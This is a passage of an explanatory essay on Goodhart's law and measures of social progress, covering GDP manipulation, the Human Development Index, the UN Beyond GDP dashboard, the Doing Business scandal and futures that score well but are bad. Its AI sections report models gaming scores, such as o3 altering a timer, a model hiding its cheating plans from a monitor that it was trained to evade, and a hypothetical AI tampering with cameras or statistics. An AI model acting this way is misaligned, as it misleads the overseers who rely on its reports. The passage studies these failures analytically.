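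Bevan and Hood conclude more cautiously that nobody knows how much of the gain was genuine. They point out that when an organisation reports that it has met its targets, all may be well, or it may have neglected whatever had no target, met the letter of the target but missed its purpose, or altered the data. The central authorities could not tell which had happened, and they did not try very hard to find out, since the government did no systematic audit.

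### Economic growth seen from space

In the health service, the people under pressure worked for the government that set the targets. When a government's own reputation depends on a figure, the government itself may alter the data. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared countries' official GDP figures with the light that satellites recorded at night. Growing economies light more streets, shops and homes, and until recently governments had little reason to manipulate what satellites could see.

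Martinez used data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. For the same growth in light, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies did. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so that a true rate of 2% becomes 2.7%. The gap remained after he accounted for many differences between countries, including their industries, which might affect how much light they give off for the same output. It was also wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer checks, which fits manipulation better than a difference in how light relates to output.

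Small exaggerations compound over time. If the commission's country reported growth of 10.5% a year and overstated it to the same degree, the official record after 30 years would show a twentyfold rise when the real rise was about 9.5-fold. A planner would not need to alter any figure itself. It could expect officials to exaggerate and forecast the official statistic correctly.

Night-time light was a good check partly because no government had made it a target. If foreign lenders started judging countries by their lights, some governments would probably leave lights on to look better to lenders.

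### AI systems and their scores

Researchers can push an AI system to raise a score much harder than a minister can push a hospital, and they can observe each step. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Chatbots usually learn from a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Asking people to check every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against one of the smaller models.

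The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose, reached a peak and fell. If *d* is a measure of how far the answers have moved from the original chatbot's, these formulas fitted the large model's score well:

- Picking the best of many answers: *d* × (α − β*d*)
- Training by reinforcement learning: *d* × (α − β log *d*)

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, for example, the benefit of picking the best answer grows until *d* is 5 and is back to zero when *d* is 10. Larger reward models, trained on more data, gave higher peaks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website shows the same rise and fall, but there it follows from an assumption about value, while here it comes from an experiment. The "true" scores in the experiment also came from a model, however.

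Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found it in newer training methods that don't use a separate reward model. That year Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's errors had a thick enough tail, a chatbot could reach any score without becoming more useful, even with the usual safeguard of keeping it close to its original behaviour. The reward models they tested had thin-tailed errors, so the milder kind of failure seems typical so far.

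Gao and his colleagues left out the adversarial variant because their models were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, and they warned against extrapolating their results to stronger ones. By 2025 stronger models were manipulating scores. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on several tasks. Asked to make a program run faster, the model altered the timer so that the program only appeared fast. It cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks and in under 1% at another. METR thought the main reason was that the model had access to the exact scoring method in the first set. An AI planner would likewise have access to the exact method statisticians use to calculate GDP.

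Watching for cheating can fail in the same way. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one AI system to read a second system's written reasoning and report plans to cheat. This worked well, but when they also trained the second system to avoid being reported, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its plans.

AI systems can also meet a target honestly and still fall short of the goal. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests in 38% of cases, but reviewers found that none of the passing code was ready for the projects to accept, because it lacked things like documentation or adequate tests of its own. In a study METR published in 2026, maintainers of such projects reviewed newer models' code and would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. METR noted that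 the models had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human programmer would. Still, the automatic tests missed much of what experts cared about, even though experts can read software line by line.

METR's best-known indicator, the time horizon, has now run into this problem. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Depending on how METR scored the cheating, the result was anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust. Anyone who saw only the highest one would think the model could do tasks that take a person almost seven weeks of full-time work.

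### AI systems that optimise a society

A few researchers have given AI systems a social objective, though only in very small simulations. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng and colleagues simulated workers who gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. An AI planner set the workers' income taxes and was scored on productivity multiplied by equality, which is almost the same as Sen's measure of average income adjusted for the Gini coefficient. The planner scored 16% higher than a leading formula from tax theory. The workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes, but the planner still did better than the formula.

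The simulated workers disliked effort, but the score of productivity times equality did not include how hard they worked. Zheng and his colleagues could see this because they had written the workers' preferences. They also tried a different score based on the workers' own wellbeing. The commission has no complete list of what ten million people care about, so it could not check its scorecard for such omissions in the same way.

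In a 2022 experiment by Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind, four players received unequal sums of money and decided how much to put into a common fund, which then grew. An AI system learned to share out the fund in whatever way would win the most votes, so the researchers did not have to choose a formula. The system trained on simulated players that imitated real ones, and its method then won majorities among real people against several standard rules, including equal shares. The method took account of how much each player could afford to give and returned little to those who gave hardly anything.

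A vote is a better target than a fixed formula in one respect, because voters can take anything they like into account. But these voters had an easier task than the commission would, because they had played under both systems and could see everything that mattered in the game. The commission would be voting on a future that nobody has experienced. Koster and his colleagues warned that a system that wins majorities might neglect minorities, and said they were not proposing government by AI.

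Their later work includes a small example of the gap between a score and what people want. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, they trained an AI system to maximise the players' total return from a shared resource, and it produced a larger and more equal surplus than the usual methods. They then studied its behaviour and wrote a similar set of rules that people could understand, which players preferred. In a larger simulation, *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues had one language model set taxes for many others, which played workers with backgrounds drawn from American census data. Such a study can show that a planner can raise a welfare score, but the simulation defines what counts as the workers' wellbeing.

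### The diamond and the camera

In all these experiments, the researchers could check the truth by some means other than the score, such as a larger model, a human reader or the rules of the game. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report that contains the paperclip advertisement, describes what might happen without such a check.

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. It contains so many locks, sensors and machines that its owners can't operate it themselves, so an AI system does. The owners can see the diamond only through a camera. The system works as follows:

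1. It considers a possible sequence of actions.
2. It predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
3. It estimates how much the owners would like that footage.
4. After repeating this for many sequences, it carries out the one with the highest estimate.

The owners can follow simple actions, such as closing a door on a thief, but they judge more complicated sequences by the footage. In some of these sequences, a thief takes the diamond, but the footage looks perfect because there is a fake on the pedestal or a picture stuck over the lens. The system chooses whichever actions lead to good footage, and tampering may be the easiest way to get it, even if the system doesn't want the diamond or wish its owners harm.

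The owners can add cameras or send someone to look. Christiano and colleagues support this but don't want to depend on it. A sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every sensor at once, including a person who visits the vault. In the worst case, AI systems could disable the visitor and write the visitor's report themselves. Christiano and colleagues also think it would be dangerous and unstable for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

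The commission would see statistics instead of footage. A planner that searches for plans with the best predicted statistics will consider both ways to make people live longer and ways to make the register of deaths incomplete. If losing 100,000 death certificates is easier than preventing 100,000 deaths, the search will favour losing the certificates.

To predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the theft, the system must in some sense have worked out that someone will tamper with the camera. The information is therefore inside the system, and the owners would only need a truthful answer to the question "Is the diamond still there?" Christiano and colleagues consider training the system on cases where people already know the answer, and hoping that it also answers truthfully in harder ones. But the system could do equally well in training by reporting what a person who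 had seen the footage would believe, because that differs from the truth only when the footage fools people.

The commission could also ask whether the registry offices will still be recording every death in year 30. If a planner had learned to report what a careful reader of the statistics would believe, it would answer yes whenever the statistics looked complete.

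## Does a dashboard of many indicators solve the problem?

The last line of the commission's scorecard is a dashboard, a set of indicators shown side by side and not added up, and the planner forecasts that every indicator will be green. This might reassure a reviewer who knows that a planner can raise one number at the expense of everything else. Children's health and clean air are harder to neglect when each has its own indicator. Economists have built broader measures of this kind for decades, often starting from an idea of Amartya Sen's.

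### From capabilities to an index

In a 1979 lecture, Sen argued that neither people's possessions nor their satisfaction shows how well off they are. A bicycle is little use to a woman whose disability prevents her from riding it, and she may have learned to be cheerful about staying at home. Sen proposed looking instead at her capabilities, the things she is able to do and be. Capabilities include options that people don't take up. For example, someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but is able to eat more.

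Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten capabilities, including bodily health, play, ties to other people and control over one's political and material surroundings. She thinks every government owes its citizens a minimum of each, and that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Sen has declined to fix a list, because he thinks each society should choose its own through public discussion.

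The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq brought the approach into official statistics. In 1990 he launched the Human Development Report at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), along with the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. Sen thought a single number was far too crude. By Sen's account, Haq replied that he needed a measure "of the same level of vulgarity" as national income, but one that reflected more of people's lives.

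UNDP's technical notes set a bottom and a top value for each component.

| Component | Counts as 0 | Counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected schooling for a child starting school now | 0 years | 18 years |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years |
| National income per person, adjusted for local prices | $100 | $75,000 |

Each component's score is the distance a country has covered from the bottom value to the top. For income, UNDP uses logarithms, because an extra $1,000 matters more to poor people. The education score is the average of the two schooling scores, and the index is the geometric mean of the three results:

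HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Take a rich country with a life expectancy of 82, 17 years of expected schooling, 13 years of average schooling and an income of $60,000 per person:

- Health: (82 − 20) ÷ (85 − 20) = 0.954
- Education: (17/18 + 13/15) ÷ 2 = 0.906
- Income: log(60,000 ÷ 100) ÷ log(75,000 ÷ 100) = 0.966
- Index: (0.954 × 0.906 × 0.966)^(1/3) = 0.94

Anything above the top value still counts as 1, so the index can never exceed 1. No transformation, however good, could add more than 0.06 to this country's score.

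Suppose the commission's plan raised this country's life expectancy to 300 and its income to $1.2 million per person, and left schooling unchanged. The country's index would rise to 0.97, the same as with a life expectancy of 85 and an income of $75,000. If AI tutors also taught people as much in less time, so that adults averaged 10 years of school instead of 13, the index would be 0.93, lower than it is today.

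UNDP caps life expectancy at 85 years, which it describes as a realistic aim for countries, and income at $75,000, citing research that found little gain in wellbeing from higher incomes. The caps work well enough for comparing Niger with Norway. Without them, the plan would score 1.77, almost entirely because of the 300-year lifespan, so the commission would mostly be measuring life expectancy.

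### The prices inside the index

Until 2010, UNDP added the three components together, so a high income could fully make up for terrible health. It then began multiplying them to limit this. In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), the economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected that few users would notice how much income the new formula treated as equal to a year of life. He calculated that if life expectancy fell by a year, the index would stay unchanged with about 50 cents of extra income per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in Qatar.

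The current formula still has this property. In the rich country above, about $6,600 more per person would make up for losing a year of life expectancy. In a country with an income of $1,000 per person and a life expectancy of 60, about $60 would be enough. A poor country's health service could therefore collapse while modest economic growth kept its index rising.

Jeni Klugman, who then directed the Human Development Report, replied with two colleagues that the index measures capabilities and that nobody should read its weights as the price of a life. This is a fair defence of a figure that UNDP publishes each year to prompt debate. But a planner trying to raise the index would use those weights as prices, because it would have to decide whether to spend the next dollar on clinics or on something that raises income.

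### Adding up or showing side by side

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on measuring economic performance and social progress. Their 2009 report compared national statistics to the instruments in a car. A driver needs to know both the speed and the remaining fuel, and a meter that added the two would be useless. They wanted to measure present wellbeing separately from sustainability, because a country can live well for years by using up its forests and savings. They also recognised that large dashboards mix unlike indicators and don't show which matter most.

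*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, is the most ambitious attempt to apply this idea to every country. The UN Secretary-General appointed the group's 14 experts, including Stiglitz, in May 2025. The report recommends 31 indicators to accompany GDP.

| Part of the dashboard | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in armed conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
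| Current wellbeing | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, homicides, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, the wealth of the richest 1%, overlapping deprivations |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Natural assets, trust in other people, young people without work or schooling |

The experts preferred indicators that are relevant to policy, easy to understand and based on internationally agreed methods. They also wanted figures that statisticians already publish regularly for much of the world's population. Close to half of the indicators they chose come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015. The experts included only outcomes and left out what they call "enablers", such as research and state capacity. People they consulted had warned them against indicators that were politically sensitive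 or based on disputed methods.

These rules are sensible for a dashboard that governments can start using at once, but they favour whatever countries already measure. That is the first step in Yankelovich's account of the McNamara fallacy. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP tries to prevent the later steps. It says that torture and forced disappearances cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics, and it calls for qualitative monitoring and strong institutions alongside the figures.

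The multidimensional poverty index, one of the 31 indicators, captures overlap between deprivations that separate indicators would miss. If 20% of people lack clean water and 20% lack schooling, they could be the same people or two different groups. The index, which Sabina Alkire, James Foster and Maria Emma Santos developed, counts how many deprivations each household suffers at once. It multiplies the share of people who are poor by the average share of deprivations they face. If 20% of people are poor and they face half of the listed deprivations on average, the index is 0.10.

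None of the 31 indicators measures AI directly, although the experts think that judging AI only by what it adds to GDP would be "myopic". They warn that mass unemployment and new weapons could accompany faster growth, and that AI's effects may be as far-reaching as those of the printing press. They think AI is unlikely to leave any area of their framework unaffected, so they recommend a permanent expert body to revise the indicators as technology changes. Such a body could replace an indicator once people noticed it was meaningless, but this would not help a commission that has to vote in year 0 on the indicators of year 30.

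### The missing headline number

The experts concede that people can't tell from a dashboard whether a country is better off overall when some indicators improve and others get worse. They discussed adding a headline number but did not reach consensus. One option was to take household income per person and lower it where inequality was above a fixed level. Another would also lower it for poor health or dirty air, much as Jones and Klenow adjusted consumption for short lives and long working hours. They note that researchers have evidence for how heavily to weight life expectancy, but not yet for several other dimensions.

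Commentators mostly welcomed the dashboard and worried about the same gap. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed about a dozen published reactions and found that some commentators thought a composite index, which combines several indicators into one number by fixed weights, was necessary to compete with GDP. Others feared that a single number would undermine the purpose of moving beyond GDP. Critics also thought 31 indicators might be too many for governments to act on, and that the list covers biodiversity and the global commons poorly.

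Several economists have proposed headline numbers of their own. *Progressing Beyond GDP* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026) suggests a composite index of living standards and a measure called gross national sustainable development. Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues describe an "equivalent income" that adjusts a country's income for life expectancy and for inequality in lifespans and income. Enrico Giovannini was a member of the UN group.

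Member states are still deciding what to do with the proposal. Spain collected more than 160 submissions over the summer and circulated a paper on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations (2026). Governments broadly agreed on a limited set of comparable indicators that each country could adapt, but they disagreed about headline numbers. Some wanted none, some wanted a few and some wanted a single index. The United Nations says the talks will resume on 10 November 2026, with Spain and Malaysia leading them towards a General Assembly resolution.

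Some countries are already working with the statistics they have. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics, and Britain tracks 59 wellbeing indicators. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, reports that Indonesia, Trinidad and Tobago, Ethiopia, Ghana and Zambia are assessing whether their existing data are good enough. In The Star's *UN proposes new way to measure progress beyond GDP* (2026), the Malaysian economist Yeah Kim Leng says his country's statisticians could expand a dashboard they already run. They would need more staff and money for yearly surveys, and he expects human rights and inclusivity to be hard to define and measure.

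Publishing a dashboard is also easier than using one to govern. In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026) draw on their time leading Iceland and Scotland, which both adopted national indicators. They think the greatest risk is that governments will agree in principle but act slowly, and they want the indicators to shape budgets. Once governments use indicators to allocate money, however, the indicators become targets.

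### Weights from people's choices

Anyone who turns a dashboard into one number has to choose weights for its components. Statisticians can derive the weights from patterns in the data, a method the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP criticises for hiding value judgments. They can also ask experts and the public, or give every component equal weight, as UNDP does, which the group calls "essentially arbitrary".

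In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot worked out a way to derive weights from people's choices. They compiled a list of 136 aspects of life from the work of economists, psychologists and philosophers, then asked roughly 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that differed in a few of those aspects. Some questions offered a little more of one good thing or a lot more of another.

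If people split evenly between a plan that raises their security by one step and a plan that raises their free time by two, then a step of security is worth two steps of free time to them. With enough such choices, researchers can estimate a weight for every aspect, and the change in wellbeing is:

change = (weight 1 × change in aspect 1) + (weight 2 × change in aspect 2) + …

Aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom received high weights, as did happiness and life satisfaction. This approach deals with one of Kimball's objections to targeting satisfaction alone, because people can give weight to things that don't make them more satisfied. It also has an advantage over UNDP's formula because the weights come from the people whose lives are affected.

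The weights describe small changes from people's current lives, like the willingness-to-pay figures in cost-benefit analysis. A person with one free hour a day will give up much more security for another hour than a person with 16 will. Benjamin and his colleagues could repeat the survey every few years and link the results, as statisticians do for GDP. But the commission needs weights for a country in which people live 300 years and perhaps have no jobs, and nobody can interview those people. The survey's choices are also hypothetical, so people may give the answer that sounds better.

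### What more indicators do to the planner

The website example in the last section shows how much a longer list can help. The true value was the sum of four numbers whose squares could not add up to more than 100, and it started at 18. If the planner maximises some of the four and ignores the rest, it ends at these values:

| Numbers in the proxy | Value of each measured number | Value of each unmeasured number | True value |
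|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | none left out | 20 |

Each extra indicator improves the final result. But even when the proxy includes three of the four indicators, people end up worse off than they started, and the omitted one still falls to zero, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts.

A longer list can make the loss smaller. If there were 32 such numbers and the planner counted 31 of them, the final value would be less than 2% below the best possible, which a defender of dashboards could reasonably call close enough. But this assumes that the numbers can be added up, so that a surplus in the others makes up for losing one. If value is a product, as in Neth's example of a world without beauty, leaving out one number of 32 is as bad as leaving out 31. Nussbaum's view that no capability can stand in for another has a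 similar consequence. The commission would therefore need to know whether gains elsewhere could make up for the missing feature, as they might for street lighting but perhaps not for the freedom to leave.

The planner also has to trade the indicators off against each other, even if the reviewers never do. Suppose it has two plans, and each is equally likely to be better on any of the 31 indicators, independently of the rest. The chance that one plan is better on all of them is about one in a billion. Real indicators often rise and fall together, so the actual chance is higher, but in most pairs of good plans, each will still be better on some indicators. The planner has to choose one plan to propose. If nobody has given it weights, the rule it uses to choose will still weight the indicators implicitly, and the commission will see only the lights for the chosen plan.

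A commission might avoid weighting the indicators by requiring every light to be green. Somebody then has to set the threshold for green, and the planner has no reason to go beyond it. English ambulance services recorded many arrivals just inside their eight-minute target for the same reason. Some lights would also be easy to turn green in ways that nobody wanted. One of the 31 indicators is the share of young people not in education, employment or training. If machines did most of the work in an economy, a planner could keep that share low by enrolling young people in courses that taught them nothing.

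Having several indicators could still make reviewers less prone to surrogation, as it did for the managers in the accounting experiments.

### Several judges at once

AI researchers have tested whether using several scores protects against overoptimisation. Thomas Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), repeated the kind of experiment that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had run, with a large reward model in the place of human judgment. Instead of one small reward model, they trained five on the same data from different random starting points, and called the group an ensemble. They tried three ways to combine the five scores:

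- The average.
- The lowest score.
- The average minus a penalty for disagreement, which is a constant multiplied by the variance of the scores.

Suppose five models give one answer scores of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2, and all give another answer a 6. The average favours the first answer, by 6.8 to 6. The lowest score favours the second, by 6 to 2, and so does the penalised average with a constant of 0.5, by 6 to 3.9. The models' disagreement about the first answer is a warning that four of them may have made an error that the fifth did not.

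Coste and colleagues found that the two cautious rules almost eliminated overoptimisation when a chatbot picked the best of many answers, and improved the results by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot prevented it without lowering quality. The models were small by today's standards, and the study again used a model's score as the "truth".

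Within months, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduced the exploitation of errors but did not end it, because all the models in an ensemble sometimes made the same mistake. For example, they could all prefer answers written as lists, so the chatbot wrote more lists and the models did not disagree enough to reveal the error. Ensembles whose models had differed since the earliest stage of training caught more errors than ensembles whose models differed only in the last stage.

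Ted Moskovitz and colleagues came closer to a dashboard in 2023, when they trained a small language model on two scores that measured different things, a reply's overlap with a reference answer and whether it had the right intention. Raising either score improved replies up to a point and then made them worse, according to a separate evaluation. That point moved when they used both scores together, because the scores were correlated. They therefore stopped the model from pushing either score beyond its useful range. They needed the separate evaluation to find that range, and the commission has no such evaluation for year 30.

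Indicators on a dashboard can share mistakes too, even when they seem to cover separate parts of life. Household income, the poverty rate and real GDP all depend on measures of inflation. If the statistics office understated inflation by one percentage point a year, after 30 years it would overstate real incomes by about 35%. Several indicators would look better than they should, and a reviewer might take their agreement as confirmation. Night-time light was a better check on GDP because it came from satellites, not from the officials who reported GDP.

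### The Doing Business index

Governments competed over the World Bank's Doing Business project, a composite index that scored countries from 2003 on how easy it was to run a company. In its later years it covered about 190 economies and gave equal weight to ten areas, such as getting a building permit, paying taxes and enforcing a contract. A country's rank attracted far more attention than the details. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered the Russian government to raise the country from 120th to 20th by 2018, and Narendra Modi's government set out to bring India into the top 50.

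Many governments did simplify their rules, which was the purpose. But the index measured the rules on paper. In 2015, Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared it with surveys of firms and found almost no connection between the official time to get a permit and the time firms reported. Favoured firms made deals with officials, so a government could improve its score without making life easier for most businesses.

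Small changes in method could also alter a country's rank. Chile fell from 34th to 57th under President Michelle Bachelet. In 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised and said changes to the method explained much of the fall. An outside audit found no evidence that anyone had manipulated Chile's data.

Two years later the Bank did find irregularities, in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. It hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the firm's 2021 report, staff preparing the ranking published in 2017 had China falling from 78th to 85th while the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, pressed the team to improve the result. The team changed some of the data, and China stayed in 78th place. Georgieva, who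 was leading the International Monetary Fund by the time of the report, rejected its findings about her, and the Fund's board kept her in the post.

The World Bank ended its Doing Business index in September 2021. Measuring ten areas had not protected the index from manipulation, because the staff who recorded the data were under pressure and the reward depended on the total score. They could shift the total with a few small changes in whichever areas were easiest to reconsider.

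In 2024 the Bank published the first edition of a replacement, called Business Ready, covering 50 economies. It is closer to a dashboard because it scores each subject separately and gives no overall ranking. Officials can no longer ask for a higher rank, but they could still ask for a better score on a subject such as taxes. The Bank also asks firms how long things take in practice and publishes its data for others to check.

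## Which futures would score well and still be bad?

The Doing Business index went wrong partly because World Bank staff changed the data. But a country could also report honest figures, with every light on its dashboard green, and still be somewhere that people today would refuse to live. Novelists, philosophers and AI researchers have described several such places, and their descriptions support a short argument:

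1. Some futures would score well on the commission's card.
2. Those futures are bad.
3. A good score is therefore not enough to show that a future is good.

One convincing example would be enough, but people disagree about most of the examples.

### Pleasant lives with something missing

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the government grows babies in bottles, stunts the embryos it intends for dull jobs, and trains all children to like the life planned for them. Adults have work, company, casual sex and soma, a drug that lifts any bad mood. Families no longer exist, and the government locks away Shakespeare and most of science because they might make people restless.

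Huxley's citizens would report high life satisfaction, and statisticians would find almost no crime, unemployment or loneliness. Two other rows would disappoint the commission. People stay youthful until about 60 and then die, and the government holds back labour-saving inventions because it thinks more free time would make workers unhappy. But a planner could give these people 300-year lives and let machines do more of the work without making them any freer. They would still be unable to choose a harder or more serious life, and hardly any of them would want one. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties every year, would put this society near the bottom, but no statistic would show how shallow its friendships and entertainments are.

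The people in philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine lose even more. He first described the machine in 1974, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces his 1989 version. In that version, a person can enter the machine for life and have any experiences they like, such as the experience of writing a great poem or loving someone who loves them back. They forget having entered, so they never suspect that none of it is real.

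If a plan put all ten million people in the commission's country into such machines, they could live for 300 years and rate their lives at nearly 10. GDP would be high if the machines were expensive. People would report no loneliness in surveys, because they would tell interviewers about friends who don't exist. The diaries that statisticians use to learn how people spend their time would be full of dinners and walks that never happened. Officials could discover this by counting the people in machines, but no statistical office does so now.

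In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines a society full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and compares it to "a Disneyland without children". It could come about if people moved their minds into computers and, under pressure to compete, replaced one part after another with faster software that felt nothing. If the census counted the resulting systems as people, GDP and lifespan could look excellent. The systems might rate their lives 9.2 out of 10 because they had inherited the habit of answering such questions, and the register might show no extra deaths. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so no existing indicator would reveal that nobody was conscious.

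### Losing influence while the figures improve

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future that could arrive without any AI system seizing power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voters and shoppers influence them deliberately, but the paper argues that it matters more that companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour.

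If AI systems do most of the work, this dependence weakens. In relative disempowerment, one of two results Kulveit and colleagues distinguish, people may still grow richer, through shares or payments from the state, while making fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. GDP and technology advance quickly, crime and petty corruption fall, and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones.

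In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. This would show up in figures on hunger and housing, but possibly too late for people to do much about it. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task, so the early figures would be reassuring.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if governments tried to solve this by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them, as in some oil states. Their argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons rather than measurements. It also assumes that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of this kind share the assumption of uninterrupted technological progress.

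### A utopia that falls short

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) starts from a future that almost anyone would approve of, a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, war has ended, and Earth is a natural paradise. This future would score well on every row of the scorecard, and its people would have the freedom that Huxley's citizens lack.

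Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this future could still lose most of the value people could have achieved. Its inhabitants might own digital minds and treat them as tools. They might ban some very valuable kind of experience, much as governments now ban most recreational drugs. They might also stay in one solar system when they could have filled galaxies with good lives. These mistakes would not necessarily make the people who made them unhappy.

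They suggest multiplying factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, as with happiness and beauty in Neth's example. With five factors, each scored from 0 to 1, a future that scores 0.9 on four and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.73, but its value is only 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.03. If all five scores are random, three-quarters of futures have a value below about 0.034, and one in a thousand has a value of 0.48 or more.

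| Future | Rows that look good | What may be missing | Existing statistic that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brave New World* | Satisfaction, jobs, crime | Freedom and depth | Ratings of political rights, but nothing for depth |
| Experience machine | Lifespan, satisfaction, safety | Contact with reality and other people | None, though officials could count the users |
| No conscious inhabitants | All, if the census counts the machines | Anyone who can feel | None |
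| Relative disempowerment | GDP, crime, public services | People's influence | Workers' share of national income, in part |
| Common-sense utopia | All | Most of the value that was possible | None |

### Who would choose the machine?

Nozick expected most people to refuse his experience machine. Many philosophers took this as a refutation of hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a person's life go well or badly. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested the original story on 79 students, and 66 preferred reality.

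The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were mostly attached to the life they already had, which psychologists call status quo bias. In 2010 he reversed the story by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life in a machine, and to decide whether to leave it. He gave different groups different descriptions of the real life waiting for them. Weijers instead asked people to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had been much happier in the machine. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) kept Boris but made him equally happy in both.

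| Researcher | Choice | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter the machine and leave ordinary life | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in it, when the real life is in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in it, when the real life is a millionaire's in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Stay in it, when the real life is unlike the one they know | 59% |
| Weijers | Boris should enter, and would be happier there | 55% |
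| Rowland | Boris should enter, but would be no happier there | 10% |

De Brigard's results show that many people who would never enter the machine would not leave it either. De Brigard (2025) still holds in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that status quo bias and a dislike of risk can explain the refusals. But his groups were small. With 24 students, a result of 50% is compatible with a true share of about 30% to 70%. His reversed stories also make the machine the status quo, so they may replace a bias against the machine with a bias toward it.

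Status quo bias alone can't explain why 87% stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison but only 50% stayed when it was life in Monaco. Rowland thinks many people value reality but value pleasure more. That would also explain the answers about Boris, since people chose the machine for him when it offered much more happiness and chose reality when the machine offered no extra happiness.

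A hedonist can explain Rowland's result too. Someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still pick the real life if it is equally pleasant, because they lose nothing and reality may be worth something. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who are more sympathetic to hedonism, also suspect that people judge the real life morally better because it does some good for others, which wouldn't make it better for the person living it. Even a large majority can also be wrong about what is valuable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that Rowland's participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But he asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who picked the real life thought it made no difference.

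People care about each other as well as reality when they make these choices. Weijers surveyed Americans online for *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). Of 140 people offered a machine that served only one person, 42% said they would enter. Of another 101 people, who were told that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, 68% said they would. This suggests how a country could end up in the machines even if most people refused at first, since each person who entered would leave the others with fewer reasons to stay out.

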